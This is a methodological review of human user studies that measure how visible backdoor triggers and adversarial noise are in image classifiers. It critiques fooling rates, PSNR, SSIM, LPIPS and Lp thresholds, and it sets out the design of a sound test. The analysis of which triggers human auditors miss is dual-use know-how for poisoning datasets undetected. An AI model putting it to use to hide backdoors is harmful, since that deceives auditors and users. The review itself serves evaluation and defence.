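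The LSB result on CIFAR-10 also suggests that the smaller number of answers, 60, is right. Changing half the colour values by one level out of 255 would give a PSNR of 51.1 dB, and people should hardly be able to see such a change. A fooling rate of 43.3% would be five standard errors below chance with 1,500 answers, strong evidence that people did see the change, but only one standard error below chance with 60, which guessing easily explains. If 60 is right, the 95% interval for Poison Ink on ImageNet runs from about 41% to 65%, and its lead over LSB is one answer.

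### Triggers that viewers can see

Some attacks don't try to hide the trigger. In VSSC, an attack by Wang and colleagues, a generative model edits a suitable object into the photograph, such as a harness on a dog. Wang and colleagues showed 40 participants a mix of ten photographs with an added harness and ten that had shown a harness from the start, then asked which were poisoned. They used a harness in every photograph because its presence would otherwise have revealed the edited ones. The participants had received instructions on the features and mechanisms of the attacks.

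Viewers misjudged 58.5% of the edited photographs and 44.0% of the others. This gives a d′ of −0.06, with a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.11 if we treat the 800 answers as independent. For these twenty photographs, this is good evidence that people couldn't tell an added harness from a real one. The result concerns what Liu and colleagues call visual benignness. We can't rank its fooling rate of 51.3% against the 35.4% for WaNet in the same paper, because the WaNet viewers were looking for any sign of a warp, while the VSSC viewers were judging whether an object they could plainly see was genuine.

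Han and colleagues also rely on features that look natural. Their attack targets programs that detect computer-generated faces, and its triggers are a rougher skin texture, a broad smile, or a broad smile on a younger face. Viewers flagged these in 5, 6 and 4 of 44 answers, compared with 1 of 44 for clean faces. They flagged a BadNets patch 27 times and a blended cartoon every time, but WaNet only 3 times, slightly less often than any of the natural triggers. The natural triggers are clearly less suspicious than the patch and the cartoon, as Han and colleagues claim. The test doesn't settle whether they are as unsuspicious as clean faces, because even the difference between 6 and 1 of 44 could be chance (p is about 0.11, again if the answers are independent).

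### One altered image in a group

InvLBA hides its trigger in images that a generative model produces to enlarge a small training set. Xiang and colleagues made 200 groups of five images from each of three datasets and told 20 people what backdoor triggers typically look like. The participants chose the wrong image in 80.78% of groups for CIFAR-10, 80.43% for ten ImageNet classes and 79.45% for photographs of cars. Xiang and colleagues call the result "statistically indistinguishable" from guessing but give neither a statistical test nor a confidence interval.

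The claim is probably right in this case. A test with only 200 answers per dataset couldn't produce 80.78%, because each answer would count for half a percentage point. The reported figures fit 4,000 answers, as expected if all 20 people judged all 200 groups. The 95% intervals would then extend about 1.2 points on either side, ignoring any dependence between answers. Even for cars, where viewers did best, they would have found the altered image at most about 22% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

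Xiang and colleagues tested only their own attack, so their test lacks a trigger that people can see. The other papers included attacks such as a patch or a blended picture, and their viewers caught most of those images, so we know that the viewers were paying attention and understood the task. In Xiang and colleagues' design, each participant judged 600 groups, or 3,000 images, and people who had stopped looking carefully would also be wrong 80% of the time. Xiang and colleagues also note that generated images contain flaws that make triggers harder to identify. They don't state whether the four clean images in each group were generated or ordinary photographs, so it isn't clear how much of the result depends on such flaws.

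A test with event-camera data shows another way a group test can mislead. These cameras record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures. In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) asked 25 people to find the one altered recording among four. At one strength of their "dynamic" trigger, 96% of participants found it. At a tenth of that strength, only 4% did, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

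The 4% that Abad and colleagues take as a sign of exceptional stealth is one correct answer from 25 people. If the trigger were invisible, people would have been guessing, and about six should have been right. Guessing would produce one or no correct answers less than 1% of the time. If everyone saw the same four recordings, one of the clean ones may have looked odd and attracted most of the votes. The result would then depend heavily on which clean recordings the researchers chose.

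### Which images, which viewers, which screen

Results can differ greatly between sets of pictures. Wang and colleagues and Han and colleagues both tested an attack that hides a different pattern in each image, which the first paper calls SSBA and the second ISSBA. Its d′ was about 0.8 in the first test and 3.2 in the second. The tests used different pictures and may have used different implementations, so we can't judge how visible the attack is in general from either test alone.

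Small samples can also miss flaws that affect only some images. If a trigger leaves an obvious mark on one picture in ten, a random sample of ten altered pictures contains no marked pictures 35% of the time. With 25 pictures the risk falls to 7%, and with 50 to about 0.5%. Adding participants doesn't reduce this risk, because they all look at the same pictures. The choice of pictures matters too. Wang and colleagues state that they selected the images for the competing attacks at random, but they don't say how they selected the ten for their own.

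We know little about most of the participants. *Poison Ink* used young volunteers who knew about backdoor attacks, and Abad and colleagues recruited researchers, practitioners and students with varying deep learning experience. The other papers don't explain how they recruited their 20 to 40 participants, who may well have been colleagues and students. Such people may be better than most at spotting digital flaws, or they may share the researchers' ideas about what a trigger looks like. It is hard to say which way this biases the results.

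Briefing has a clearer effect, because people who know what to look for should find more triggers than an auditor who suspects nothing. A failure by well-briefed viewers is therefore stronger evidence that a trigger is invisible. But the content of the briefing matters. Nguyen and Tran explained the attack people were about to see, while the briefing for InvLBA covered triggers in general. Someone who has learned to look for patches and stripes may not be prepared for a subtle change made by an image generator.

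None of the six papers describes how large the images were on the screen or how long people could look at them. For CIFAR-10, the size could determine the result. At one screen pixel per image pixel, a 3×3 patch is under a millimetre wide on a typical desktop monitor, but it is almost a centimetre wide if the software enlarges the picture to ten centimetres wide. The method of enlargement also matters, because some software smooths the picture, which can blur a faint trigger.

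In all six papers, the researchers tested their own attack and chose its strength, the settings of competing attacks and the pictures. A researcher who sees that a trigger is too obvious can weaken it before the test, and has less reason to do the same for a rival attack. The study of twenty attacks by Liu and colleagues is less open to this problem because it was mainly meant to compare other people's attacks. There is no sign that anyone cheated in the six papers, and Han and colleagues published a result in which WaNet did better than their own triggers.

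### Why a score near chance is not enough

None of the six papers gives a confidence interval for its fooling rates, so we can't tell whether the triggers are invisible to people or the tests were too small to show that people can see them.

Suppose viewers in a pair test choose correctly 60% of the time in the long run. With 60 answers, they need at least 39 correct for the result to differ significantly from guessing in a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. They would reach 39 only about one time in four. Otherwise, the researchers could truthfully report "no significant difference from guessing", even though people can partly see the trigger.

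To have an 80% chance of detecting a true success rate p, a pair test needs about this many independent answers:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

This gives 194 answers for p = 0.60, about 780 for p = 0.55 and about 4,900 for p = 0.52. Ruling out a smaller ability requires a larger test, and no finite test can establish that viewers are right exactly 50% of the time.

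Researchers can instead decide beforehand how much ability they would still call invisible. If they choose 55%, they have to show that the upper end of the interval for the success rate lies below 55%. When viewers really are guessing, a test has an 80% chance of showing this (with a one-sided 95% limit) if it has about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 620

independent answers. In practice, answers about the same picture aren't independent, because something odd in the clean version can mislead everyone who sees it. If m people judge each pair and their answers have a correlation of r, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 30 people and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45, and the test needs about 1,500 answers, or 30 people judging 50 pairs each. That is the size *Poison Ink* describes, but 60 answers would fall far short of it.

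An average near chance can also hide a few people who see the trigger very well. If 2 of 40 viewers always recognise it and the rest guess, the group is right 52.5% of the time, so even a careful test with a 55% limit could pass the trigger as invisible. An organisation could still detect the trigger by having those two viewers check its images.

### What a sound test would specify

Researchers should first write down a claim that the test could refute, for example that people who have never seen the originals can't tell triggered images from clean ones. The claim determines whether viewers see the original, other clean images or neither, and whether they see the label. It also determines whether the test uses poisoned training images or triggered images from the finished system. If viewers aren't supposed to see the original, the altered and unaltered images should come from different photographs.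 In the *WaNet* test, both versions of each sign were in the same set of 50, so an attentive viewer could compare them from memory.

The images should be a random sample, large enough to include uncommon flaws, and saved in the format a real viewer would receive. Fifty altered images per dataset is a reasonable minimum. The paper should state the images' size on the screen in centimetres, the viewing distance, how the images were enlarged, how long people had to look and whether they could zoom in. It should also quote the briefing in full. An auditor can usually zoom in and take as long as necessary, so a quick glance at a small image tests a much weaker claim.

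Participants should come from outside the research group, and the paper should explain how the researchers recruited them and whether participants earned money for correct answers. Some trials should contain an obvious trigger, to check that people are still paying attention. Ideally, another team would choose the settings for all the attacks, or the researchers would fix and publish the settings before anyone saw an image.

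For single images, the paper should report the detection rate, the false alarm rate and d′. For pairs and groups, it should report the share of correct answers and the chance level. Confidence intervals should account for variation among both viewers and images, which researchers can estimate by repeatedly resampling both. Results for each viewer and each image would show whether a few viewers or images account for most of the detections.

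A fooling rate, like an image score, should be reported with the attack success rate. In the *Poison Ink* test on CIFAR-10, people could barely tell the LSB images from clean ones, if at all, but the LSB trigger worked only 15% of the time, even before the images were transformed.

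## What did the largest user study find?

Liu and colleagues published their comparison of twenty attacks in 2022 in the proceedings of ESORICS, a European conference on computer security. It covers ten backdoor attacks and ten evasion attacks, which alter a picture so that an unmodified model misclassifies it. Some backdoor attacks have more than one version, which brings the total to 23 settings. The researchers scored all 23 with 24 measures and collected 30,369 judgements from computer science students.

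No later study of similar size seems to have tested backdoor triggers. The closest, *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people. It tested only evasion attacks, three that change colours and three that use an image generator.

### Three questionnaires

Liu and colleagues applied every attack to six datasets. CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs (GTSRB) and ImageNet are photographs of objects, signs and scenes. The other three contain digits. MNIST-M has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, SVHN has house numbers from Google Street View, and SYNDIGIT has computer-generated digits. Only the ImageNet pictures are large. For each attack on each dataset, the researchers made 1,000 altered images and averaged the scores.

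Each questionnaire had 20 items and gave the student one of the three viewer roles described earlier. Informed viewers saw an original next to a second image and said whether the two looked identical. One pair in ten was identical. Knowledgeable viewers first saw three clean images from a dataset, then judged 20 other images from it as benign or suspicious. Referenceless viewers did the same without the three clean images.

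The researchers sent the questionnaires to final-year and graduate students at their own three institutions and received 504, 512 and 510 responses. They wanted people who resembled system administrators and users of machine learning, and some of the students already knew about attacks on models. The median time was 91 seconds for 20 pairs (about 4.6 seconds each) and 66 seconds for 20 single images with references (about 3.3 seconds each). An auditor who studied each image for a minute might notice more.

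The researchers first planned to recruit workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They ran a trial of 200 questionnaires, at 50 cents each, that included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones. Workers called about half of the pairs different in both cases, as they would if they were clicking at random, so the researchers gave up on the platform. Without the control pairs, they might have taken those answers as evidence that people can't see the attacks.

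### More detections, but more false alarms

The table shows the average detection and false alarm rates, along with two measures calculated from them. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well viewers can tell altered images from unaltered ones, separately from how readily they flag images. The error rate is the one the same viewers would have if half the images were altered.

| Viewer has | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Wrong answers, half altered |
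|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 | 15% |
| Similar clean images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 | 25% |
| Neither | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 | 28% |

Viewers without references detected more altered images than knowledgeable viewers did, contrary to what Liu and colleagues had expected. The researchers therefore rejected the common claim that novices who don't know the dataset are likely to miss altered images. They also observed that people without references flag images more readily and raise more false alarms.

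That observation undercuts the conclusion, because the viewers without references also flagged nearly twice as many clean images. If the knowledgeable viewers had kept their d′ of 1.5 but had a false alarm rate of 23.7%, they would have detected about 77% of the altered images. If the viewers without references had kept their false alarm rate to 12.5%, they would have detected about 51%. By these figures, viewers without references were the worst at telling altered images from clean ones, and they detected more altered images because they were more willing to flag any image.

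The size of the difference is less certain, because each rate pools 23 attacks and six datasets, and pooling can distort d′. Suppose viewers flag 95% of the altered images and 50% of the unaltered ones in one dataset, and 50% and 5% in another. d′ is 1.6 in both datasets, but the pooled rates of 72.5% and 27.5% give a d′ of only 1.2, because viewers are more willing to flag images in the first dataset than in the second.

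This readiness varied in the study. Without references, viewers flagged 48.8% of the clean MNIST-M images, which look odd even unaltered, but less than 5.5% of the clean ImageNet images. With references, the MNIST-M rate fell to 30.3%. The spread between datasets was therefore wider without references, so pooling probably lowered that d′ more, which could explain part of the drop from 1.5 to 1.2. The error rates in the last column are plain averages, so pooling doesn't distort them in this way. They differ by only three percentage points, although they depend on where viewers set their threshold. Separate detection and false alarm rates for each dataset would show how much three reference pictures help people tell altered images from clean ones. The published figures do show that the pictures make people less likely to flag a clean image.

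The d′ of 2.3 for informed viewers is also not strictly comparable with the other two, because informed viewers compared two pictures, while the others judged whether a single picture looked suspicious. A student who called a blurred clean photograph suspicious may have been right that it looked that way.

Pooled averages also hide how much the attacks differ. Viewers without references flagged 32.6% of the *WaNet* images and 98.6% of those with the square trigger, a patch from an attack called TrojanNN. The effect of suspicion is especially clear for *WaNet*. Viewers who had similar clean images flagged 17.8% of its warped pictures, so the detection rate nearly doubled without references. But people could hardly tell the warped pictures from clean ones either way. Based on the pooled false alarm rates, d′ was about 0.2 with similar clean images and 0.3 without references. In the test by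 Nguyen and Tran, whose viewers had learned beforehand what the warp looks like, d′ was 1.2.

### Which triggers people noticed

Liu and colleagues sorted the 23 settings into patches, noise and transformations of the whole picture, and found large differences between these families:

| Family | Settings | With the original | With similar clean images | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, evasion | 9 | 62.0% | 49.4% | 54–61% |
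| Noise, backdoor | 3 | 70–80% | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Patches | 5 | 92.7% | 89.0% | 89–92% |
| Transformations | 6 | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |

All the patches are backdoor triggers. People noticed them almost every time, whichever references they had, because a square block of strange pixels looks wrong even to someone who has never seen the original.

The noise in backdoor attacks was easier to see than the noise in evasion attacks. An evasion attacker can compute a faint pattern tailored to one picture and one existing model. In a backdoor attack, a model must learn the trigger reliably from examples, which Liu and colleagues suggest is difficult with very weak noise. The "IP" in IP-A, one of the three noise triggers, stands for "invisible perturbation", and its inventors called the trigger "hardly perceptible".

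The range of 70% to 80% for these three triggers is probably too low for viewers who had the original. If each of the 23 settings counts equally, the overall average of 75.9% means the detection rates add up to 1,746 percentage points. The evasion noise accounts for 558, the patches for 464 and the transformations for 437. This leaves 287 for the three noise triggers, or about 96% each. The same calculation for viewers with similar clean images gives about 80%, which fits the stated range.

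Evasion noise also lowers the overall averages, making backdoor triggers seem harder to notice than they were. Without it, the average detection rate is about 85% when participants saw the image beside the original and about 70% when they saw it with similar clean images. Of the remaining 14 settings, 13 are backdoor triggers and one is an evasion attack that randomly shifts hue and saturation. For HiddenTrigger, a backdoor attack that hides its trigger until the model is in use, the researchers tested the poisoned training images. Images containing the trigger would probably have been easier to notice.

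Detection fell most for transformations when viewers couldn't see the original, and the Instagram filter had the largest drop. Viewers noticed the filter in 98.6% of pairs but flagged only 33% to 39% of filtered pictures shown without the original. Calculated with the pooled false alarm rates, d′ falls from 3.8 to between 0.3 and 0.9.

Filtered pictures still drew more suspicion than clean ones, and Fazlija and colleagues reached a similar result for other colour changes. Their participants rated how modified each picture looked, without seeing its original. An attack counted as imperceptible only if the average ratings of altered and real pictures differed by no more than a tolerance fixed in advance:

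|average rating of altered pictures − average rating of real pictures| ≤ 0.2

None of the six attacks met this standard. The test was stricter than most because participants first had to pass checks for colour blindness and for understanding the task. Including people who can't distinguish certain colours would make a colour change seem better hidden than it is.

### Large photographs and tiny digits

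The scores for each attack followed much the same pattern on all six datasets, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the dataset is not a significant factor in numerical assessments, but it clearly affected viewers' judgments. In their comparison of three datasets for knowledgeable viewers, small patches were harder to spot in ImageNet photographs than in the tiny pictures, and so were transformations, especially *WaNet* and the blended picture. Noise was less conspicuous in photographs with complex content. On the plain backgrounds of SYNDIGIT, people found most of the attacks suspicious, whatever kind of change they made.

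The way the questionnaires displayed the images may have added to these differences. The researchers shrank ImageNet images from about 224 to 200 pixels across, which blends neighbouring pixels and can soften fine noise. They enlarged the small images to four times their width and height, so a 4×4 patch on a 32×32 image became a 16×16 block. The finding that larger images hide triggers better therefore comes from comparing slightly shrunken large images with greatly enlarged small ones.

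The differences between datasets are also less precise than the averages. Knowledgeable viewers gave 10,209 answers, and dividing these among 23 settings and six datasets leaves at most about 74 for each combination. A detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, so the general pattern across many attacks is more reliable than any single attack's result on one dataset.

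### How well the measures rank the attacks

To compare the scores with human judgement, Liu and colleagues calculated, for each measure, Spearman's ρ between the 23 settings' average scores and their detection rates. If the measures predict detection well, ρ should be strongly negative for PSNR and SSIM and strongly positive for the others.

| | All attacks, with the original | All attacks, with similar clean images | All attacks, with neither | Noise only, with similar clean images | Noise only, with neither |
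|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| L1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| L0 | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all ranked the attacks fairly well when viewers had the original image, but their correlations with viewers' judgments were weaker when viewers didn't have it. For example, the Instagram filter has the worst PSNR of all the attacks, 12.6 dB, but most people who saw only the filtered picture did not flag it. Another of the 24 measures, which computes the angle between the colour values of the two images, did about as well as LPIPS in all three experiments.

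LPIPS correlates slightly better than PSNR with detection when viewers lack the original (0.59 against 0.48 with no references at all), but the lead is too small to mean much. MSE, L2 and PSNR differ here mostly in how the researchers averaged and rescaled them, yet their absolute correlations with detection by viewers with no references are 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48. The averaging alone can therefore produce a gap of 0.06.

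With only 23 settings, all the correlations are uncertain. If we treat the settings as independent, the 95% interval for the PSNR correlation, in absolute value, is about 0.6 to 0.9 for informed viewers and about 0.1 to 0.75 for referenceless viewers. Several of the evasion attacks are close variants of one another, so the true uncertainty is larger.

L0 correlates with detection in the wrong direction. Patches have a much smaller L0 than noise, but viewers caught them most often, so an attacker who relied on L0 to judge how well a trigger was hidden would choose patches.

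#### Noise by itself

The measures did much better among the 12 settings that use noise. When people saw similar clean images but not the original, the correlation for LPIPS rose from 0.64 to 0.81. When they saw neither, it rose from 0.59 to 0.75. PSNR and SSIM improved by at least as much, L0 changed sign, and L1 became about as good as PSNR. When every attack makes the same kind of change, the measures mainly have to capture how strong that change is. Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations within the other families. People noticed nearly all of the patches, so there was little variation for the measures to predict.

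L-infinity failed on noise, with correlations of 0.05 and 0.04, probably because of how the attacks are designed. Six of the evasion attacks can change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255, and all six reach that limit somewhere in the picture, so their L-infinity distances are practically equal and can't be used to rank them. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack has no such limit. Its L-infinity distance is slightly larger than that of the six, but its total change is by far the smallest, and informed viewers noticed it least often (23.3%). L-infinity would presumably do better if the same attack were run at several limits.

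A small test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) supports this explanation. The paper concerns evasion attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean images and labeled each one. They flagged 42% of the altered images when the limit was 16 levels and 27.4% when it was 8. They also made more mistakes on the clean images at the lower limit, so their ability to tell the two apart fell by more than you would expect from the detection rates alone.

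The same paper compared four attacks, all with an L-infinity limit of 16 levels. Ten people each saw 40 altered images, ten from each attack, and chose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. L-infinity can't explain these differences because the limit was the same for all four attacks. The rates measure only which attacks look worse than others. Participants had to choose half the images, so the four rates must average about 50% however visible the changes are. A rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the images would pass an inspection.

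The 27.4% detection rate at 8 levels is also well below what Liu and colleagues found for noise with the same limit. Viewers detected their nine evasion attacks 49.4% of the time on average when they had similar clean images for reference, and more often when they had none, even though the average includes the much fainter C&W. The two tests used different attacks, pictures and viewers. A limit of 8/255 evidently doesn't correspond to a fixed chance of detection.

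### What happens to the published thresholds

A few of the settings show why a good ranking doesn't give a threshold. The last column lists the detection rate with the original, or the family average where Liu and colleagues don't state the individual rate in the text.

| Attack | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Noticed beside the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W (evasion) | 44.3 | 0.996 | 0.0002 | 23.3% |
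| IP-A | 34.6 | 0.962 | 0.007 | noise triggers: 70–80%, probably more |
| WaNet | 33.6 | 0.983 | 0.003 | 28.5% |
| BadNets | 25.2 | 0.953 | 0.034 | patches: 92.7% |
| Square | 19.0 | 0.874 | 0.072 | 98.9% |
| Watermark | 17.4 | 0.660 | 0.122 | 98.7% |
| Instagram | 12.6 | 0.722 | 0.083 | 98.6% |

Lin and colleagues used a PSNR range of 26 to 34 dB for triggers they call imperceptible, but this range includes both changes that most people miss and changes that most people see. *WaNet* falls inside it, and informed viewers noticed it in 28.5% of pairs. IP-A's PSNR is 1 dB higher than *WaNet*'s, but it belongs to a group that most viewers noticed. The other two noise triggers in that group, AdvDoor and HiddenTrigger, are also in the range, at 28.1 and 27.4 dB, as are the six evasion attacks with a limit of 8 levels, at 30.4 to 32.8 dB. The average for all nine noise-based evasion attacks implies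 that informed viewers noticed these six at least 56% of the time, even if they noticed two of the other three in every pair.

This doesn't prove that people would notice the triggers of Lin and colleagues, which are noise on ImageNet photographs. Noise was harder to see on those photographs, and the rates above come mostly from tiny pictures. The range alone doesn't show whether people would notice these triggers, so someone would have to test them on viewers.

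SSIM and LPIPS rank *WaNet* ahead of IP-A, as the viewers did. But BadNets has nearly the same SSIM (0.953) as PGD, a noise-based evasion attack (0.957). If we counted anything above 0.95 as invisible, we would include the BadNets patch, which belongs to a family that people noticed 92.7% of the time.

The LPIPS threshold of 0.5 performs worst. An auditor who relied on it would have passed every altered image in the study, because all 23 settings score below it. The highest score is 0.122, for the watermark, the other trigger from TrojanNN, which viewers noticed in 98.7% of pairs. Halving the threshold to 0.25, to allow for the different scale on which Laidlaw and colleagues computed their distances, would not change this result.

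Abad and colleagues apply the threshold to their own alternative triggers. They measured LPIPS values below 0.11 for the original triggers of BadNets, *WaNet* and the blended picture. Of their four attacks, only Input-Aware exceeded 0.5. It generates a separate trigger for each picture and reached 0.59 on TinyImageNet.

Differences between LPIPS implementations could affect this comparison, and Liu and colleagues don't name the network they used. They report an LPIPS of 0.034 for BadNets and 0.007 for the blended picture, averaged over six datasets. Tajalli and colleagues report the opposite order on CIFAR-10, with 0.0044 for BadNets and 0.0483 for the blended picture. For each trigger, the two studies' PSNRs are within about 1.3 dB, so a difference in trigger strength probably doesn't fully explain the reversal.

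Discrepancies are about sevenfold, so a different implementation could conceivably lift the watermark above 0.5, which would take a factor of only about four. For patches such as BadNets, though, the values in the Tajalli study are lower, and so even further from the threshold. The 0.5 cut-off's failure on patches therefore doesn't depend on the LPIPS implementation in the user study.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people on noise of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels out of 255. Participants first saw two examples, a clean image and a "highly perturbed" one with a limit of 8/255. When they had the original for comparison, they noticed most noise of this size, which attack papers often treat as small enough to hide a change. The alternative triggers of Abad and colleagues have L-infinity limits from 8/255 to 32/255.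 Many of these triggers are probably visible on small pictures if they use their full allowance, although Abad and colleagues describe them as consistently stealthy at every limit.

A threshold can also overstate how visible a trigger is. Any sensible PSNR cut-off would count the Instagram filter, at 12.6 dB, as obvious, which is right for an owner who compares the picture with the original. But the knowledgeable and referenceless viewers flagged the filter less often than they flagged evasion noise on average, even though most of that noise has a PSNR above 30 dB, so no single cut-off could suit all three kinds of viewer.

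For noise on small pictures, the study narrows down where a cut-off for informed viewers could lie. At 30 to 33 dB, most of these viewers noticed the noise. Even at 44.3 dB, they called 23.3% of the C&W pairs different, compared with 5.2% of identical pairs, so some of the alterations were still visible. Pixels in those images change by only about two levels out of 255 on average, but C&W alters some pictures more than others because it changes each one as much as needed to make the model misclassify it. The pictures people noticed may have been the ones with the largest changes.

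## Why do people notice changes that the measures rate as small?

Psychologists call the smallest change that a person notices the just-noticeable difference. If a measure matched human sight, all altered pictures would have about the same score at this point. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether this holds for evasion attacks. The same question applies to triggers.

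Participants began each trial with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels wide. Each press of an arrow key made a change one step stronger, and they stopped when they thought the picture looked different. They could go back to the original at any time. They didn't know what kind of change to expect. Sen and colleagues used ten kinds, which altered anywhere from one colour value to all 268,203 in the picture. Eight of them moved the chosen values by one level per step, raising those below 128 and lowering the rest. The other two added noise from an evasion attack. Sixty-eight workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk took part, and the analysis covers the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

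The table lists some of the medians, with the PSNR that each one implies.

| Photograph | Change | Values changed | Size when noticed (levels of 255) | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 28.6 |
| Panda | Central square, 101 pixels wide | 30,603 | 6 | 42.0 |
| Panda | Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 42.6 |
| Panda | Scattered dots, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 48.0 |
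| Macaw | Whole picture | 268,203 | 8.5 | 29.5 |
| Macaw | Noise from an evasion attack | most of the picture | typically 2 | 42.0 |
| Cat | Central square, 101 pixels wide | 30,603 | 12 | 36.0 |
| Cat | Scattered dots, red only | 288 | 62 | 42.0 |
| Cat | Around the eyes, red only | 288 | 37 | 46.5 |
| Cat | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 288 | 35 | 46.9 |

For the panda picture alone, the PSNR at which people noticed a change ranges from 28.6 to 48.0 dB. The mean squared errors differ by a factor of almost 90, although all these pictures were equally noticeable by the participants' own standard. Any PSNR cut-off between the two values would count some visible changes as invisible, or some invisible changes as visible.

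### Grain on pebbles and grain in the sky

If the same faint grain covers a whole photograph of a pebble beach under a clear sky, most people will see it in the sky and miss it among the pebbles. Vision depends heavily on differences between neighbouring points, and the pebbles already have so many that a few more are hard to pick out. PSNR is the same wherever the grain lies. SSIM is lower in flat windows, but the software then averages the scores of all the windows. With the two window scores worked out earlier, 0.96 for texture and 0.48 for a flat area, a picture that is one-tenth sky would still average about 0.91, even though a viewer needs to see the grain in only one place to notice it.

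The same dependence on neighbouring pixels explains why people tolerate a large change if it is smooth. On the macaw image, they noticed evasion noise at a typical change of 2 levels, but noticed a change to the whole picture only at 8.5 levels. Shifting all the values in an area together preserves most of the differences between neighbouring pixels, whereas noise creates new ones everywhere.

The border of an altered area also creates new differences. People noticed the central square on the panda at 6 levels and the change to the whole picture at 9.5, so altering more of the photograph made the alteration harder to see. Every Lp distance implies that the larger change should be at least as easy to notice, because extending a change of fixed size to more pixels leaves L-infinity the same and increases the others. Sen and colleagues suspect that the panda's black-and-white coat made the edge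 of the square stand out.

### A patch on a large photograph

PSNR averages the squared error over the whole picture, so it can rate a change as small even when people notice it in one area. The rectangle on the cat covers 96 of 89,401 pixels, or about a thousandth of the photograph. Viewers noticed it when its values had moved by 35 levels, but the root-mean-square change over the whole picture was only 1.1 levels, which gives a PSNR of 46.9 dB. Attack papers regularly describe triggers with much lower PSNRs as imperceptible.

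The position of a change matters as well. For any change of a levels to s values, every Lp distance with p above 0 has the form

Lp = a × s^(1/p)

The dots and the eye pixels on the cat both have s = 288, so if some Lp distance matched human sight, people would have noticed both at the same a. But they noticed the change around the eyes at 37 levels and the scattered dots at 62. Sen and colleagues attribute this to attention, because people look at an animal's eyes. That is plausible, but the eye pixels are also close together while the dots are isolated, and a clump may be easier to see anywhere in the image. Testing an equally compact group of red pixels on the cat's flank would have distinguished the two explanations.

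Colour has a similar effect. People noticed scattered dots on the panda image at a strength of 31 levels when all three colour values of a pixel changed, and at 57.5 levels when only red changed. Both versions alter 288 values, so their Lp distances are equal at any given strength. Changing all three values probably alters a dot's brightness more than changing red alone.

Of the measures that Sen and colleagues tried, the L3 distance came closest to giving all the just-noticeable pictures the same score. It adds up the cubes of the changes, so it gives large local changes more weight than L2 does, but unlike L-infinity, it also counts the smaller changes in the rest of the picture. For the patch and the noise in the earlier worked example, on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the L2 distances are 4.16 for the patch and 12.2 for the noise, but the L3 distances are 2.40 and 1.67. L3 therefore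 ranks the patch as the larger change, which agrees with how readily people notice patches. But the just-noticeable pictures still varied considerably in their L3 distance, and the result comes from three photographs. Nobody seems to have checked whether L3 predicts how often people notice triggers.

### A bookshelf that moves by one pixel

Conversely, some changes that the measures rate as large are hard to see. Shifting a photograph of a bookshelf one pixel to the left changes the pixel values at the edge of every book, but a viewer sees the same shelf. People recognise a scene by how its parts are arranged, and they have no reason to remember exactly where each edge was in the frame.

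Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the examples of two tiny photographs, of a dog and a horse, that an earlier attack had slightly shifted or rotated. Both look much like their originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed in each. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, which corresponds to a PSNR of 10.9 dB or less, lower than that of the Instagram filter in the largest user study. The SSIM for the horse is 0.36. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) also uses slight rotation as an example and adds the reverse case, in which removing an important edge changes what a person sees but hardly changes the Lp distance.

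A warp is a shift that varies from place to place, which is why most viewers can miss the changes *WaNet* makes even when its PSNR is mediocre. They miss the warp only while shapes stay believable. A bent shelf would reveal it, as misshapen traffic signs did in the original test of *WaNet*.

### A blue umbrella and a blue road

Suppose software turns a grey umbrella blue in one photograph and a grey road blue in another, changing the pixels by the same amount. Only the road looks wrong, because umbrellas come in many colours. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) used this difference in an evasion attack, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. The attack changes a picture's colours but keeps its lightness, so SSIM computed on luminance should stay close to 1 whatever the new colours are.

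Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an altered photograph and its original together for three seconds and chose which one looked realistic. When the software kept colours close to the original only in the region where colour was most predictable, workers chose the recoloured picture 42.7% of the time. When it did so in all eight regions, they chose it 47.6% of the time. Each attack received at least 2,000 answers, for a margin of error of about two points, so workers probably did slightly better than chance (50%) even in the second case. They may well have seen that the colours differed in most pairs but been unsure which version was real.

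This helps to explain why viewers without the original so often accepted the colour filter. Every full-reference measure compares a picture only with its original, whereas these viewers compared it with everything they knew about roads, umbrellas and cameras.

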